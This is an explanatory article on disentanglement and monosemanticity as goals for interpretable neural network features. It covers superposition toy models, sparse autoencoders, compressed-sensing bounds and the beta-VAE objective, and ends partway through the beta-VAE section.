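# Disentanglement and monosemanticity as goals for interpretable neural features

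## What disentangled and monosemantic features are

Disentanglement and monosemanticity are two goals that machine-learning researchers set for the internal representations of neural networks. Under both goals, each part of a representation should have its own meaning, so that a person can interpret it without examining all the others. Disentanglement comes from older research on how networks learn useful descriptions of data, mostly images. It typically aims to separate a few variables, such as an object's colour or orientation. Monosemanticity comes from attempts to reverse-engineer trained networks, especially language models, where researchers try to separate thousands or millions of narrow concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any one input.

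### Activations, units and directions

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations, and passes them to the next layer. A layer with 512 numbers represents each network input as a point in a 512-dimensional space. A unit is one coordinate of such a list. It may be a neuron in an image classifier, one dimension of the short code that an image generator turns into a picture, or one entry in a dictionary that a researcher has fitted to a network's activations.

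A direction is a weighted sum of units. In a layer of two neurons with activations a and b, the value a lies along one direction and the sum a + b along another. In word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words in a language model, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen", so the difference between "woman" and "man" works as a direction for gender. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a representation linear when its features correspond to directions. If two features have the values x₁ and x₂ on some input, the activation vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are their directions. Linearity concerns only this step from feature values to activations. The values themselves may depend on the input in a very complicated way. For example, whether a photograph shows a dog is not a simple function of its pixels.

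Factors and features are easy to confuse. A factor is a variable that someone assumes generated the data, such as an object's colour, and it usually has a name and labels in advance. A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, even if no one had thought of it. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature but could not settle on one. The definition they mostly had in mind equates features with the neurons of a sufficiently large model, so it doesn't depend on a list of variables chosen by people.

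Variables also differ in how often they are informative. A dense variable is informative on almost every input. Orientation is an example, since every object in a photograph has some orientation. A sparse variable is zero on most inputs. Elhage and colleagues give their own names as an example. Language models have learned about several of them, though their names presumably appear in fewer than one in a million tokens (words or pieces of words).

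### Factors of variation

The goal of disentanglement goes back to *Representation Learning*, a review of the field by Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012). Their example is an image produced jointly by light sources, object shapes and surface materials. The effects of these factors mix, so a shadow can create the illusion of an edge where no object ends and alter the apparent shape of whatever it falls on. A good representation would separate the factors. Bengio, Courville and Vincent expected them to vary largely independently of one another, and wanted methods that find them in large quantities of unlabelled data.

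Bengio and colleagues distinguished disentanglement from invariance. A face recogniser that is invariant to lighting discards information about the lighting, whereas a disentangled representation keeps that information and represents it separately from other factors. Because it is hard to tell in advance which variables a later task will need, they concluded that a learner should disentangle as many factors as possible and discard as little information as is practical.

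Bengio's *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) sets a loose standard for disentanglement, under which a simple transformation of the representation, such as a linear one, should recover each factor, ideally from only a few elements. The strict standard requires the units of a code to match the factors one to one. In a strictly disentangled code for pictures of a chair under a lamp, one unit changes when, and only when, the chair turns, and another does the same for the lamp's position. This standard fits the generative models that came after Bengio's paper. Elhage and colleagues describe researchers training a variational autoencoder (VAE) or a generative adversarial network (GAN), two kinds of network that build images from a short code, and trying to make each dimension of the code correspond to one major feature of the problem, such as rotation, lighting or gender. Early studies often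 supplied the factors in advance, and fully unsupervised ones began to appear around 2016.

### Neurons with unrelated meanings

The second goal is monosemanticity, which means that a neuron responds to one concept. It arose because some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied individual neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, and found that many had a clear meaning. Some detect curves of a particular orientation, and as a picture rotates, the activation of one such neuron falls while that of its neighbour rises. But neuron 4e:55 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To test whether it was detecting a visual property that cats and cars share, *Zoom In* optimised images to excite it. The images showed cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common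 element.

Polysemantic neurons make the connections in a network hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single weight between them combines 25 connections between meanings that nobody can consider separately.

Language models show the same thing in a worse form. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, report a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding and looked for better units among the directions. Their decomposition writes each activation vector x as

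x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + f₃(x)d₃ + …

where b is a constant vector, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f is the strength of that feature on the input, zero in most cases. The layer had 512 neurons, and the run that they analysed most closely gave 4,096 features. A set of directions larger than the number of dimensions is an overcomplete dictionary. To find theirs, Bricken and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds a model's activations from a few active entries of a dictionary that it learns along the way. The monosemantic ideal has thereby moved from neurons to directions: a long inventory of them, each tracking one concept, with only a few in use at a time.

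### Sixteen coloured shapes

Elhage and colleagues borrow an example from neuroscience that makes the two ideals easy to compare. There are sixteen possible pictures, four shapes in each of four colours. Let the colours be red, green, blue and yellow and the shapes circle, triangle, square and star, with the numbers 1 to 4 in that order. A red triangle then has these three codes, among others:

| Code | Red triangle | Units above zero |
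|---|---|---|
| Two dense units: colour, shape | (1, 2) | 2 of 2 |
| Eight units: four colours, then four shapes | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | 2 of 8 |
| Sixteen units: one per coloured shape | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 of 16 |

Suppose the list of concepts has two entries, colour and shape. The two-unit code matches this list exactly. In the eight-unit code, each unit still carries information about only one factor, a property called modularity. But colour occupies four units, so the code lacks completeness, which requires a single unit to capture each factor. In the sixteen-unit code, every unit carries information about both colour and shape.

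If the list is instead the eight words from "red" to "star", the eight-unit code fits it, while the colour unit of the two-unit code covers four concepts at once. If the list has sixteen entries, one for each coloured shape, only the sixteen-unit code fits. The eight-unit code's unit for red is then polysemantic, because it responds to four different entries. The pictures and the codes are the same in each case and only the list changes, so a code is "separate" only relative to a list of concepts.

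In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) traces the example to a 1989 paper by Thorpe. He calls the sixteen-unit code monosemantic and says the eight-unit code uses "a different set of features". He also cautions about linear probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers fit to activations to find out what information the activations contain. A probe for red would succeed on the sixteen-unit code because it can add up the four units for red things. Yet Olah does not think this code has a red feature. On his view, information can be present and easy to extract without being one of the code's features.

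The codes also differ in what a later layer can compute from them. Suppose a later unit should fire for red circles and green triangles, but for neither red triangles nor green circles. With sixteen units, it can put positive weights on the units for the two wanted pictures and zero on the rest. With eight units, no threshold on a weighted sum works, because each picture's score is a number for its colour plus a number for its shape. The two wanted pictures together contain red, green, circle and triangle once each, and so do the two unwanted ones, so both pairs have the same total score. The wanted pictures therefore can't both score above a threshold while the unwanted ones both score below it. The eight-unit code also can't distinguish some pictures with two objects. A red circle beside a blue square switches on the units for red, blue, circle and square, and so does a blue circle beside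 a red square.

In return, the eight-unit code uses fewer units than a code with one unit per combination. With ten colours and ten shapes, the same scheme would need twenty units instead of a hundred. The two-unit code uses even fewer, but it puts four unordered shapes on a line, so a single threshold can pick out circles (below 1.5) or stars (above 3.5) but never triangles alone. A single dense unit is better suited to a quantity such as size or brightness than to a set of categories.

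The original example includes an even more compact code, with four binary units. These have sixteen possible patterns, enough to give each coloured shape its own. Each unit is then on for eight of the sixteen pictures, and if the patterns are assigned at random, those eight may have nothing in common. Olah treats this as the extreme case of superposition, which means representing more features than there are dimensions, along non-orthogonal directions. The code works only if each picture shows a single coloured shape.

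### Where the goals differ

| | Disentanglement | Monosemanticity |
|---|---|---|
| Units and dimensions | No more units than dimensions, usually few | More features than dimensions, often many times more |
| Density | Mostly dense | Sparse |
| Who names the concepts | Researchers, in advance | Readers, after looking at what each feature responds to |
| Where separation comes from | Training of the representation itself | Extraction from a finished model |
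| Matching | Two-way: one factor per unit and one unit per factor | One-way: one concept per unit, though several units may share it |

These differences are tendencies, and the clearest is in the number of features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) notes that work on disentanglement generally assumes at most as many features as dimensions, whereas dictionary learning assumes more. With as many independent directions as dimensions, an activation vector has exactly one set of feature values, which can be found by inverting a matrix. With more directions, the answer is no longer unique. For example, in a plane with the three directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), the point (1, 1) can be made from one unit of each of the first two, about 1.41 units of the third alone, or infinitely many mixtures. A preference for few active features selects the third alone.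 Sparsity is therefore needed to choose among the possible answers, and Bricken and colleagues give this as the reason their problem is very different from earlier searches for sparse disentangled codes.

The features are sparse in practice. Templeton and colleagues fitted dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features to Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, and on average fewer than 300 features were active on a token. In the largest dictionary, 65 per cent of the features never became active in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves about 12 million that did. Sparsity also appears in research on disentanglement, where Bengio and colleagues list it among the general assumptions that might help a learner disentangle.

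The early programme was also broader than later work because it did not require the factors to be named in advance. The same review calls them "a priori unknown", but by 2020 Olah and colleagues observed that the disentanglement literature tended to study known features in the latent spaces (the short codes) of generative models. Training without labels does not guarantee that the resulting units follow human categories, and *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review of methods for locating concepts in networks, says this of disentangled units in particular. Researchers looking for monosemantic features name a feature after finding it. For example, InceptionV1 has neurons that respond to fine detail on one side of their field of view and coarse pattern on the other. *Zoom In* reports that these neurons were unexpected and puzzling at first, but that they probably help locate the boundary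 of an object against a blurred background.

Disentanglement researchers build the representation themselves, so they can choose its size and training objective. Researchers looking for monosemantic features usually start with a network that others trained for another purpose and leave its weights unchanged. But *Toy Models of Superposition* also considers training networks without superposition, and Bricken and colleagues tried this before they turned to sparse autoencoders.

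Authors differ most on how closely a feature must match a concept. Templeton and colleagues count a feature as specific if the concept is reliably present when the feature is active. In the sixteen-unit code, the unit for red triangles passes this test for the concept "red", although it stays at zero for three out of four red pictures. Others also require the feature to be active when the concept is present. *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024) defines monosemantic neurons by a one-to-one correlation with features of the input. *DUNE* (2026), which presents a method for splitting polysemantic neurons, checks both whether the inputs that excite a neuron share a concept and whether examples of that concept excite the neuron.

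The strict, two-way standard of disentanglement would exclude many learned features. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) compares learned features ("atoms") of three language models with sememes, the elementary units of meaning in a lexical database called HowNet. Near one-to-one matches were rare. More often, several atoms together recovered one sememe. This fails the two-way standard, but each of those atoms could still be monosemantic.

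### Axes with and without a meaning

In some representations, the coordinate axes are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues show this for word embeddings. If we multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix M and the next layer's weights by the inverse of M, the two changes cancel. The model computes the same function even though each coordinate now holds a different mixture, so there was no reason to expect the original coordinates to be meaningful.

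An activation function that works on each coordinate separately removes this freedom. ReLU, a common one, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the vector is first rotated by 45 degrees to (1.41, 0), ReLU leaves it unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1). Because the result depends on the axes, Elhage and colleagues call the basis privileged, and they usually reserve the word "neuron" for units in such a basis. A privileged basis can encourage features to line up with the axes but doesn't guarantee that they will.

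The short code inside an image generator has no special axes by default. Designers often assume that it follows a Gaussian distribution, and a round Gaussian is the same after any rotation. A code with one unit for colour plus shape and another for colour minus shape can therefore work just as well as a code with one unit for colour and another for shape. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes disentanglement as an attempt to impose a privileged basis on this kind of space. Neurons, by contrast, already have special axes, and many of them respond to one clean feature, so a neuron like 4e:55 is an anomaly that needs explaining. Elhage and colleagues hypothesize that superposition is the cause, and they ask how to recover the features despite it.

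Superposition is one possible explanation. Another is that the features are orthogonal but lie at an angle to the axes, so every neuron mixes several of them even though there are no more features than dimensions. The contrast between the two traditions also does not hold everywhere inside a language model. Templeton and colleagues worked on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, where no activation function singles out the axes.

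Recent evidence supports treating neurons as features more than the 2023 work did. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the neurons in a language model's MLP layers, where an activation function acts on each coordinate, are as sparse a basis of features as sparse autoencoders provide. This weakens the case for abandoning neurons by default, though it does not establish that each neuron has a single meaning.

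### A word with two uses

In 2020, Olah and colleagues described turning polysemantic neurons into pure features as "essentially the problem studied in the literature of disentangling representations". Many authors have since treated the two problems as the same. In their survey *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro define disentanglement as converting a polysemantic signal into monosemantic components, and they classify sparse autoencoders under "representation disentanglement". *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (2026), on language models for clinical neuroscience, describes the output of a sparse autoencoder as "monosemantic and disentangled".

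A reader who sees the word "disentangled" in a recent paper therefore has to check whether anyone compared the units with a list of factors. Sometimes there is a list, but it is short. *MonoQPM* (2026) reports disentangling features of an image classifier with 100 per cent accuracy, tested on CUBCars, a dataset that combines bird and car photographs. The method had to split every feature that responded to both birds and cars into parts that each responded to only one of them. The result is good evidence that the method can tell birds from cars, but a list of two factors can't show whether a part that responds only to birds has one meaning or several.

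## How many features a model must represent, and how often each occurs

The choice between disentanglement and monosemanticity depends first on how many features a representation has to hold compared with its dimensions, and on how often each feature is active. If there are no more features than dimensions, each feature can have its own dimension. Otherwise, some features must overlap or be left out, and which of these happens depends largely on how rare they are. Elhage and colleagues showed this in networks small enough to inspect completely, using artificial data whose features they had chosen.

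### A small network with known features

The network squeezes n numbers into m, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to restore them. Each of the n numbers is the value of one feature. A feature is active with probability p, and its value is then random and uniform between 0 and 1. Otherwise its value is zero. The network computes

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

where x is the list of feature values, h is the compressed version and x′ is the reconstruction. Column i of the matrix W, written Wᵢ, is the direction along which the network stores feature i. To read the feature back, the network takes the dot product of h with the same direction, adds a constant bᵢ (the bias) and replaces a negative result with zero. Before the ReLU, the reading for feature i is

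‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ

The first term is the feature's own value, scaled by the squared length of its direction. The sum is interference from the other active features, and it vanishes if their directions are perpendicular to Wᵢ. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the average of

Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, a weight that the researchers set. An error on a feature with twice the importance costs twice as much.

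Elhage and colleagues compared this network with one that lacks the ReLU. Storing more than m features never reduces the linear version's loss, because the interference raises the loss more than representing the extra feature lowers it. The linear version therefore keeps the m most important features, however rare they are.

With the ReLU, the result depends on p. In a network with two dimensions and five features of unequal importance, when all five features are dense, the network represents only the two most important, in perpendicular directions. When they are sparse, it represents more than two. In a version with twenty features and five dimensions, the extra features first appear in antipodal pairs, where two features point in opposite directions. Other arrangements follow as the features become rarer. With five equally important features in two dimensions, each active on 5 per cent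 of inputs, their directions form a regular pentagon.

The pentagon shows what the ReLU and the bias do. Suppose that the directions have length 1 and only the first feature is active, with value 1. The dot products with the five directions are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU correctly turns the two negative readings into zero, but the two false readings of 0.31 remain. A bias of −0.31 would remove them, but it would also reduce the true reading to 0.69. Longer directions can compensate for this. A squared length of 1.45 with a bias of −0.45 restores the reading of exactly 1, but a feature with value 0.5 then comes back as 0.28. Training produces a compromise, with a slight negative bias and slightly longer directions.

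Errors also arise when several features are active together, but this seldom happens if each feature is rare. If five independent features are each active on 5 per cent of inputs, 77 per cent of inputs activate none of them, 20 per cent activate exactly one, and only 2.3 per cent activate two or more.

The arrangements are surprisingly regular in larger toy models too. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions and measured the fraction of a dimension each feature received. The fractions clustered at a few values, such as 1/2 for antipodal pairs, 2/3 for triangles and 2/5 for pentagons. They thought there was a good chance that this geometry was at least partly specific to the toy model. The more basic finding, that sparse features can share dimensions while dense ones don't benefit from sharing, is easier to check by hand.

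### Two features in one dimension

Suppose two equally important features must share a single dimension. Each is active independently with probability p, and its value x is uniform between 0 and 1 when active and 0 otherwise. The average of x² is then p/3 and the average of x is p/2, so each feature has a variance of p/3 − p²/4.

One option is to use the dimension for the first feature, with W = [1, 0]. The network then reconstructs that feature perfectly but can only output a constant for the second. The best constant is the second feature's mean, p/2, so the expected squared error is that feature's variance, p/3 − p²/4.

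The other option is to store both features in opposite directions, with W = [1, −1] and no bias. Then h = x₁ − x₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If only one feature is active, both outputs are exact. If both are active, with x₁ larger, the outputs are x₁ − x₂ and 0, so each is wrong by x₂, the smaller of the two values. The average square of the smaller of two uniform values is 1/6, so the two squared errors add up to 1/3 on average. Both features are active with probability p², so the expected squared error is p²/3.

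| p | One feature has the dimension | Both share it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 4/7 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.000033 |

Dropping a feature and sharing produce equal error when 1/3 − p/4 = p/3, or p = 4/7. At p = 0.01, sharing produces about a hundredth as much error, because dropping a feature causes error whenever that feature is active, while sharing causes error only when both features are active. At p = 1, sharing produces four times as much error.

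These are only two of the possible solutions. Tom McGrath, a researcher at DeepMind, solved the version without biases exactly in a comment published with the paper. He found another solution when features are dense and both are important, with W close to [0.71, 0.71]. Both outputs are then the average of the two features, so they no longer distinguish one feature from the other. The expected error is half the average of (x₁ − x₂)², which again comes to p/3 − p²/4. This is the same error as giving the dimension to one feature, so sharing in opposite directions also has a lower error than this solution when p is below 4/7. Networks can also adjust the lengths of the directions and the biases, so a trained network may not change at exactly 4/7, where these particular solutions cross.

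The crossing point depends on the features' relative importance. If the second feature has an importance of I, below 1, dropping it gives a loss of I(p/3 − p²/4) and sharing gives a loss of (1 + I)p²/6. Sharing gives the lower loss when p is below 4I/(2 + 5I), which is 0.16 for a feature a tenth as important as the other. A minor feature must therefore be much rarer than an equally important one before sharing lowers the loss. Elhage and colleagues trained networks over a range of importances and sparsities and found the same three outcomes: a feature is absent, shares a dimension or has its own.

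The calculation also assumed that the features are independent. If they always occur together, representing them in opposite directions gives a loss of p/3 and is never the better choice. If they never occur together, the loss is zero. The trained networks tend to place correlated features in perpendicular directions and mutually exclusive ones in opposite directions. When there is too little room for all the correlated features, a pair can collapse into one direction that represents their sum. This matters for monosemanticity because the network has then discarded the difference between the two features, and even a perfect method for finding directions could recover only their sum.

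Reading both features back requires a nonlinear step. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) analyse a variant in which an active feature always has the value 1. At p = 0.01, the ReLU readout explains 99 per cent of the variance of each feature. The best linear readout explains 50 per cent, and this does not change as the features become rarer. A linear probe fitted to such a representation would get a mediocre score for a feature that the network can recover almost perfectly. Shi and colleagues conclude that a low probe score does not necessarily mean that a feature is absent.

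### How many dimensions sparse features need

Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, studies how many measurements are necessary to recover a long list of numbers that are mostly zero. In various settings, recovery requires

m = Ω(k log(n/k))

Here n is the number of features, which is the length of the list, and k is the maximum number active on any one input. The number of measurements, m, corresponds to the number of dimensions. Ω means "at least some constant times". The constant depends on the setting, so the formula gives the scale of the width rather than an exact value.

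With a constant of 1 and natural logarithms, a million features with 100 active at once need about 920 dimensions. Doubling the total to two million raises this to about 990, while doubling the number active at once to 200 raises it to about 1,700. The required number of dimensions therefore depends far more on how many features are active at once than on how many there are in total. For the 12 million active features in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary, with 300 active at once, the formula gives about 3,200. This is only an illustration, since 300 is an average rather than a maximum and the dictionary's entries may not match the model's own features.

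Elhage and colleagues use the bound as a ceiling on superposition in their toy model. Their proof assumes that the network reconstructs every sparse input accurately and that W roughly preserves the lengths of sparse vectors. If k stays fixed, the bound leaves room for a number of features that grows exponentially with m. In the toy model, though, the number of active features grows with the total, to roughly pn. Substituting this for k gives

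m = Ω(np log(1/p))

so that at a given p the number of features can grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions. With the constant again at 1, the ceiling is about 4 features per dimension at p = 0.1, 22 at p = 0.01 and 145 at p = 0.001.

Whether a representation can reach such figures also depends on how later layers read it. Shi and colleagues compare two kinds of readout. An algorithm that searches for the sparsest explanation of h can succeed with a width close to the bound, if the directions are suitable. A single linear map that must read every feature accurately, for every combination of k active features, needs a width that grows almost as k². Doubling k therefore roughly quadruples the width the linear map needs, but only roughly doubles the width the search algorithm needs. The linear map needs more width because each active feature adds interference to every reading and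 nothing removes it. A neural network layer lies between these cases, since it applies a linear map and one simple nonlinearity. Elhage and colleagues describe their toy model as solving the compressed-sensing problem with weaker tools.

### Few dense factors and many rare features

These results suggest a different goal for each kind of data. If pictures of a chair vary in five dense factors, such as the chair's orientation and the position of a lamp, and the code has ten dimensions, every factor can have its own dimension. Overlap would only add error, because the factors are informative in every picture. Strict disentanglement is a reasonable goal here.

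A network with fifty dense factors and the same ten dimensions has to drop some factors or blend them. No later analysis of the code can separate all fifty again, because features can share dimensions and still be recovered only if most of them are zero most of the time. Representing the factors separately requires a wider code or fewer factors.

A language model may represent millions of sparse features, far more than it has dimensions, so a one-to-one code of the model's own width would have to leave out almost all of them. The information can still be present in the model and recoverable along overlapping directions. It therefore makes more sense to look for a large set of sparse features after training, for example with a sparse autoencoder.

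Many data sets contain both dense variables, such as orientation or brightness, and sparse ones. In the toy networks, some features can have dedicated dimensions while others are in superposition, and the most important features are the last to lose their own dimension. A mixed data set may therefore call for a few dense units for the dense variables and a sparse dictionary for the rest.

Whether a variable is dense also depends on the list of concepts. For the coloured shapes, "colour" is dense and "red" is sparse. The post *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* notes that the usual models of superposition assume narrow features like "red", so they imply very large numbers of features. Someone who counts features before choosing a goal should first decide whether they need broad variables like "colour" or narrow ones like "red".

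### A possible reason why disentanglement fails

Elhage and colleagues suggest that superposition may be a major reason why generative models are hard to disentangle. Some variables, such as an object's orientation, fit the usual assumption that a few important factors explain the data. But an image generator may also benefit from representing many details that are individually rare and unimportant. If these details matter enough collectively, training would favour representations that hold them in superposition, and a method that tries to give each dimension one meaning would hurt the generator's performance.

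Designers often assume that a generator's code follows a Gaussian distribution, which may push the generator to mix many sparse features in each dimension. A single sparse variable is far from Gaussian, because it has a spike at zero and occasional large values. But by the central limit theorem, the sum of independent sparse variables looks more Gaussian as more of them are added.

A dimension that carries a single rare feature badly violates the Gaussian assumption, but one that mixes a thousand almost satisfies it. The difference shows up in kurtosis, the average fourth power of a centred variable divided by the square of its variance, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are and equals 3 for a Gaussian. For example, a feature that is zero 99 per cent of the time and otherwise uniform between −1 and 1 has a kurtosis of 180. The sum of 100 such independent features with equal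 weights has a kurtosis of about 4.8, and the sum of 1,000 has about 3.2.

The idea that generative models use superposition in their latent spaces is conjecture. Elhage and colleagues say they had not investigated these spaces, and the Gaussian argument shows only that superposition would fit the assumption of a Gaussian code, not that training produces it. Superposition also can't explain every failure to disentangle factors. If a data set has five dense factors and the code has ten dimensions, each factor can have its own dimension. When a method fails there, the more likely cause is that rotating a round Gaussian leaves it unchanged, so the Gaussian doesn't determine which axes match the factors. Superposition is a more plausible explanation for failures on photographs of varied scenes, which contain many rare details. To confirm it directly, a test would have to show that a generator's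 code contains more recoverable features than dimensions.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Similarly, polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. If a model has more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to several features. But this can also happen in a model with as many neurons as features, if the feature directions are rotated so that they don't line up with individual neurons.

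Suppose two neurons each represent one feature. Rotating and flipping the code can make the first feature point along (0.71, 0.71) and the second along (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons now change with both features, so each neuron is polysemantic. But the code still has only two features in two dimensions, and their directions are still perpendicular, since 0.71 × 0.71 − 0.71 × 0.71 = 0. Adding the two neurons' activations gives back the first feature, and subtracting the second neuron's activation from the first's gives back the second feature, once each result is multiplied by 0.71. The features don't interfere, however often they occur together.

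For this reason, Shi and colleagues define superposition by the directions of the features rather than the responses of single neurons. The directions must overlap, and one decoder must be able to recover all the features to a stated accuracy. The rotated code doesn't qualify because its directions don't overlap. To show that a layer with m dimensions holds more than m features, a researcher has to recover more than m of them. A list of polysemantic neurons doesn't provide this count, and neither does the size of a learned dictionary, because the researcher chooses it.

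Rotation is one of several alternatives. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), whose work Shi and colleagues review, studied networks with enough neurons to give every feature its own. Random starting weights can place several features on the same neuron by chance, and regularization that favours sparse activity can then preserve the accident. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* adds cases in which the task itself calls for mixing. A small network can multiply two numbers through the identity

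xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4

Some of the network's neurons respond when either x or y is large. Someone who expects one neuron for x and another for y would call these neurons polysemantic, even though the network has four neurons and the problem has only two dimensions.

The evidence on neurons in real models can't distinguish between these explanations. The post cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short descriptions of GPT-2's neurons. The descriptions explained more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons. This suggests that most single neurons have no simple meaning, but doesn't explain why. The post's author still thinks that superposition causes a substantial fraction of polysemanticity in practice, but admits to having no concrete demonstration of the alternatives in real models. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes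 in a trained model.

The distinction affects the choice of method. If the features are perpendicular and merely rotated, there are at most as many as there are dimensions. A suitable rotation can then give each feature its own unit, and disentanglement methods may help find it. If the features are in superposition, no rotation can separate them, and an overcomplete dictionary is necessary. According to the post, proposals to "solve" superposition with disentanglement methods often address only the easier case of rotated features.

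### How much superposition can gain

The example with two features in one dimension shows that sharing a dimension can reduce the loss, but the gain can be much larger. In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) proved bounds for a version of the toy model that has no biases and replaces the ReLU with an odd power, such as t³. Compared with outputting zero for every feature, the network can reduce the loss by order pm when the feature directions are perpendicular. When the directions overlap, the power is t³ and features are very rare, the reduction is of order pm³.

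Cubing helps because it shrinks small interference much more than a true signal. A false reading of 0.3 becomes 0.027, while a reading of 1 stays at 1. For ten dimensions, the formulas imply a gain of about a hundredfold, ignoring constant factors, if there are more than a thousand features and each is active on fewer than about one input in a thousand. When features are active more often, the gap between Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner's upper and lower bounds widens, so the exact gain is unknown. Under a further condition on how the values are distributed, the reduction can't exceed the order of m at any sparsity. Perpendicular directions already achieve this order at p = 1, so superposition can improve on them by at most a constant factor when features are dense.

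Those gains are in storage, where the network only has to return the values it received. Shi and colleagues review experiments on whether networks also compute with more features than they have neurons. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse features. It achieved a lower loss than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, which looked like computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then found that the task also contained an unintended linear mixture of the features, and that the advantage disappeared when they removed it.

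Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) repeated the task without the mixture. When trained with squared error, the network handled half of the features and dropped the rest. When trained with the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, it spread each feature over 5 to 7 neurons and used each neuron for 10 to 12 features. The outcome therefore depends on the training objective as well as on the number of features and their rarity. Results from tasks where a network only stores features may also not apply to tasks where it transforms them.

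### Evidence from large models

Large models are harder to test because nobody has a list of their features. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, avoided this problem by treating tokens as features. A language model has to represent more than fifty thousand tokens in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions, so by this definition it has more features than dimensions. This leaves open whether the model stores all of them with overlap or only the most frequent ones.

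Liu and colleagues first answered this in a toy model with up to 10,240 features that differ in frequency. They made superposition stronger or weaker by changing weight decay, a training setting that normally shrinks the weights. When superposition was weak, the network stored the frequent features cleanly, and the loss came from the features it dropped. How quickly the loss fell with width then depended on how steeply the frequencies fell from common to rare features. When superposition was strong, the network stored every feature, and the loss came from interference between them. The squared overlap between feature directions falls roughly in inverse proportion to the network's width, so doubling the width halved the loss for a wide range of frequency distributions. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), another toy-model study, finds that the loss falls as feature frequencies become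 more unequal, because the representation adapts to them.

Liu and colleagues then analysed four families of open language models and concluded that they show strong superposition. Loss fell with width as a power law with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, which is fairly close to the toy model's prediction of 1 but is indirect evidence. Liu and colleagues measured overlaps in the language-model head, the last matrix, which turns activations into a score for each token. Shi and colleagues point out that this leaves out the intermediate layers, where interpretability researchers usually look for concepts. Other theories also predict that loss falls as a power of model size, so a matching exponent doesn't establish that interference is the cause.

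Adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that mislead a network, provide further evidence. Interference may explain them, because an attacker can activate many slightly overlapping features whose false readings add up. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. When Stevinson and colleagues (2026) made synthetic classifiers wide enough to give each class its own direction, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. They also found that in vision transformers trained on small photographs, the pattern of successful attacks matched the pattern of interference more closely as the representation became narrower.

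If superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial attacks, networks trained to resist those attacks should contain less of it. The evidence is mixed. Gorton and Lewis (2025) found in toy models that such training reduced their estimate of features per dimension. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) estimates the effective number of features in a trained network from the activity of a sparse autoencoder, and Shi and colleagues report that this number can rise as a network becomes more robust. Whether it rises or falls seems to depend on how difficult the task is relative to the network's capacity. Because the estimate relies on a fitted autoencoder, an increase could also mean that the autoencoder divides the activations differently, not that the network represents more features.

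## Training a network so that its units are separate

Researchers can try to separate a network's units during training instead of searching for feature directions afterwards. To separate a few dense factors, they add a penalty to the training objective that favours units that vary independently. To separate many sparse concepts, they change the activation function, limit how many neurons can be active at once, or remove most of the connections. The penalties work fairly well on artificial images with known factors. In language models, the other changes have made some neurons easier to understand, with drawbacks ranging from nothing measurable to a thousandfold increase in computation.

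### The β-VAE objective

A variational autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an image x into a short code z, and a decoder, which turns the code back into an image. For each unit of the code, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The decoder receives a random draw from the Gaussian with those values, which is μ plus noise with standard deviation σ.

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, trained both parts to maximise

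E[log p(x|z)] − β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. In it, p(x|z) is the probability that the decoder gives to the original image, and E averages over the random draws. The second term penalizes q(z|x), the encoder's output for the image, for differing from p(z), a fixed Gaussian in which the units are independent and each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the first distribution is from the second. Setting β to 1 gives an ordinary VAE.

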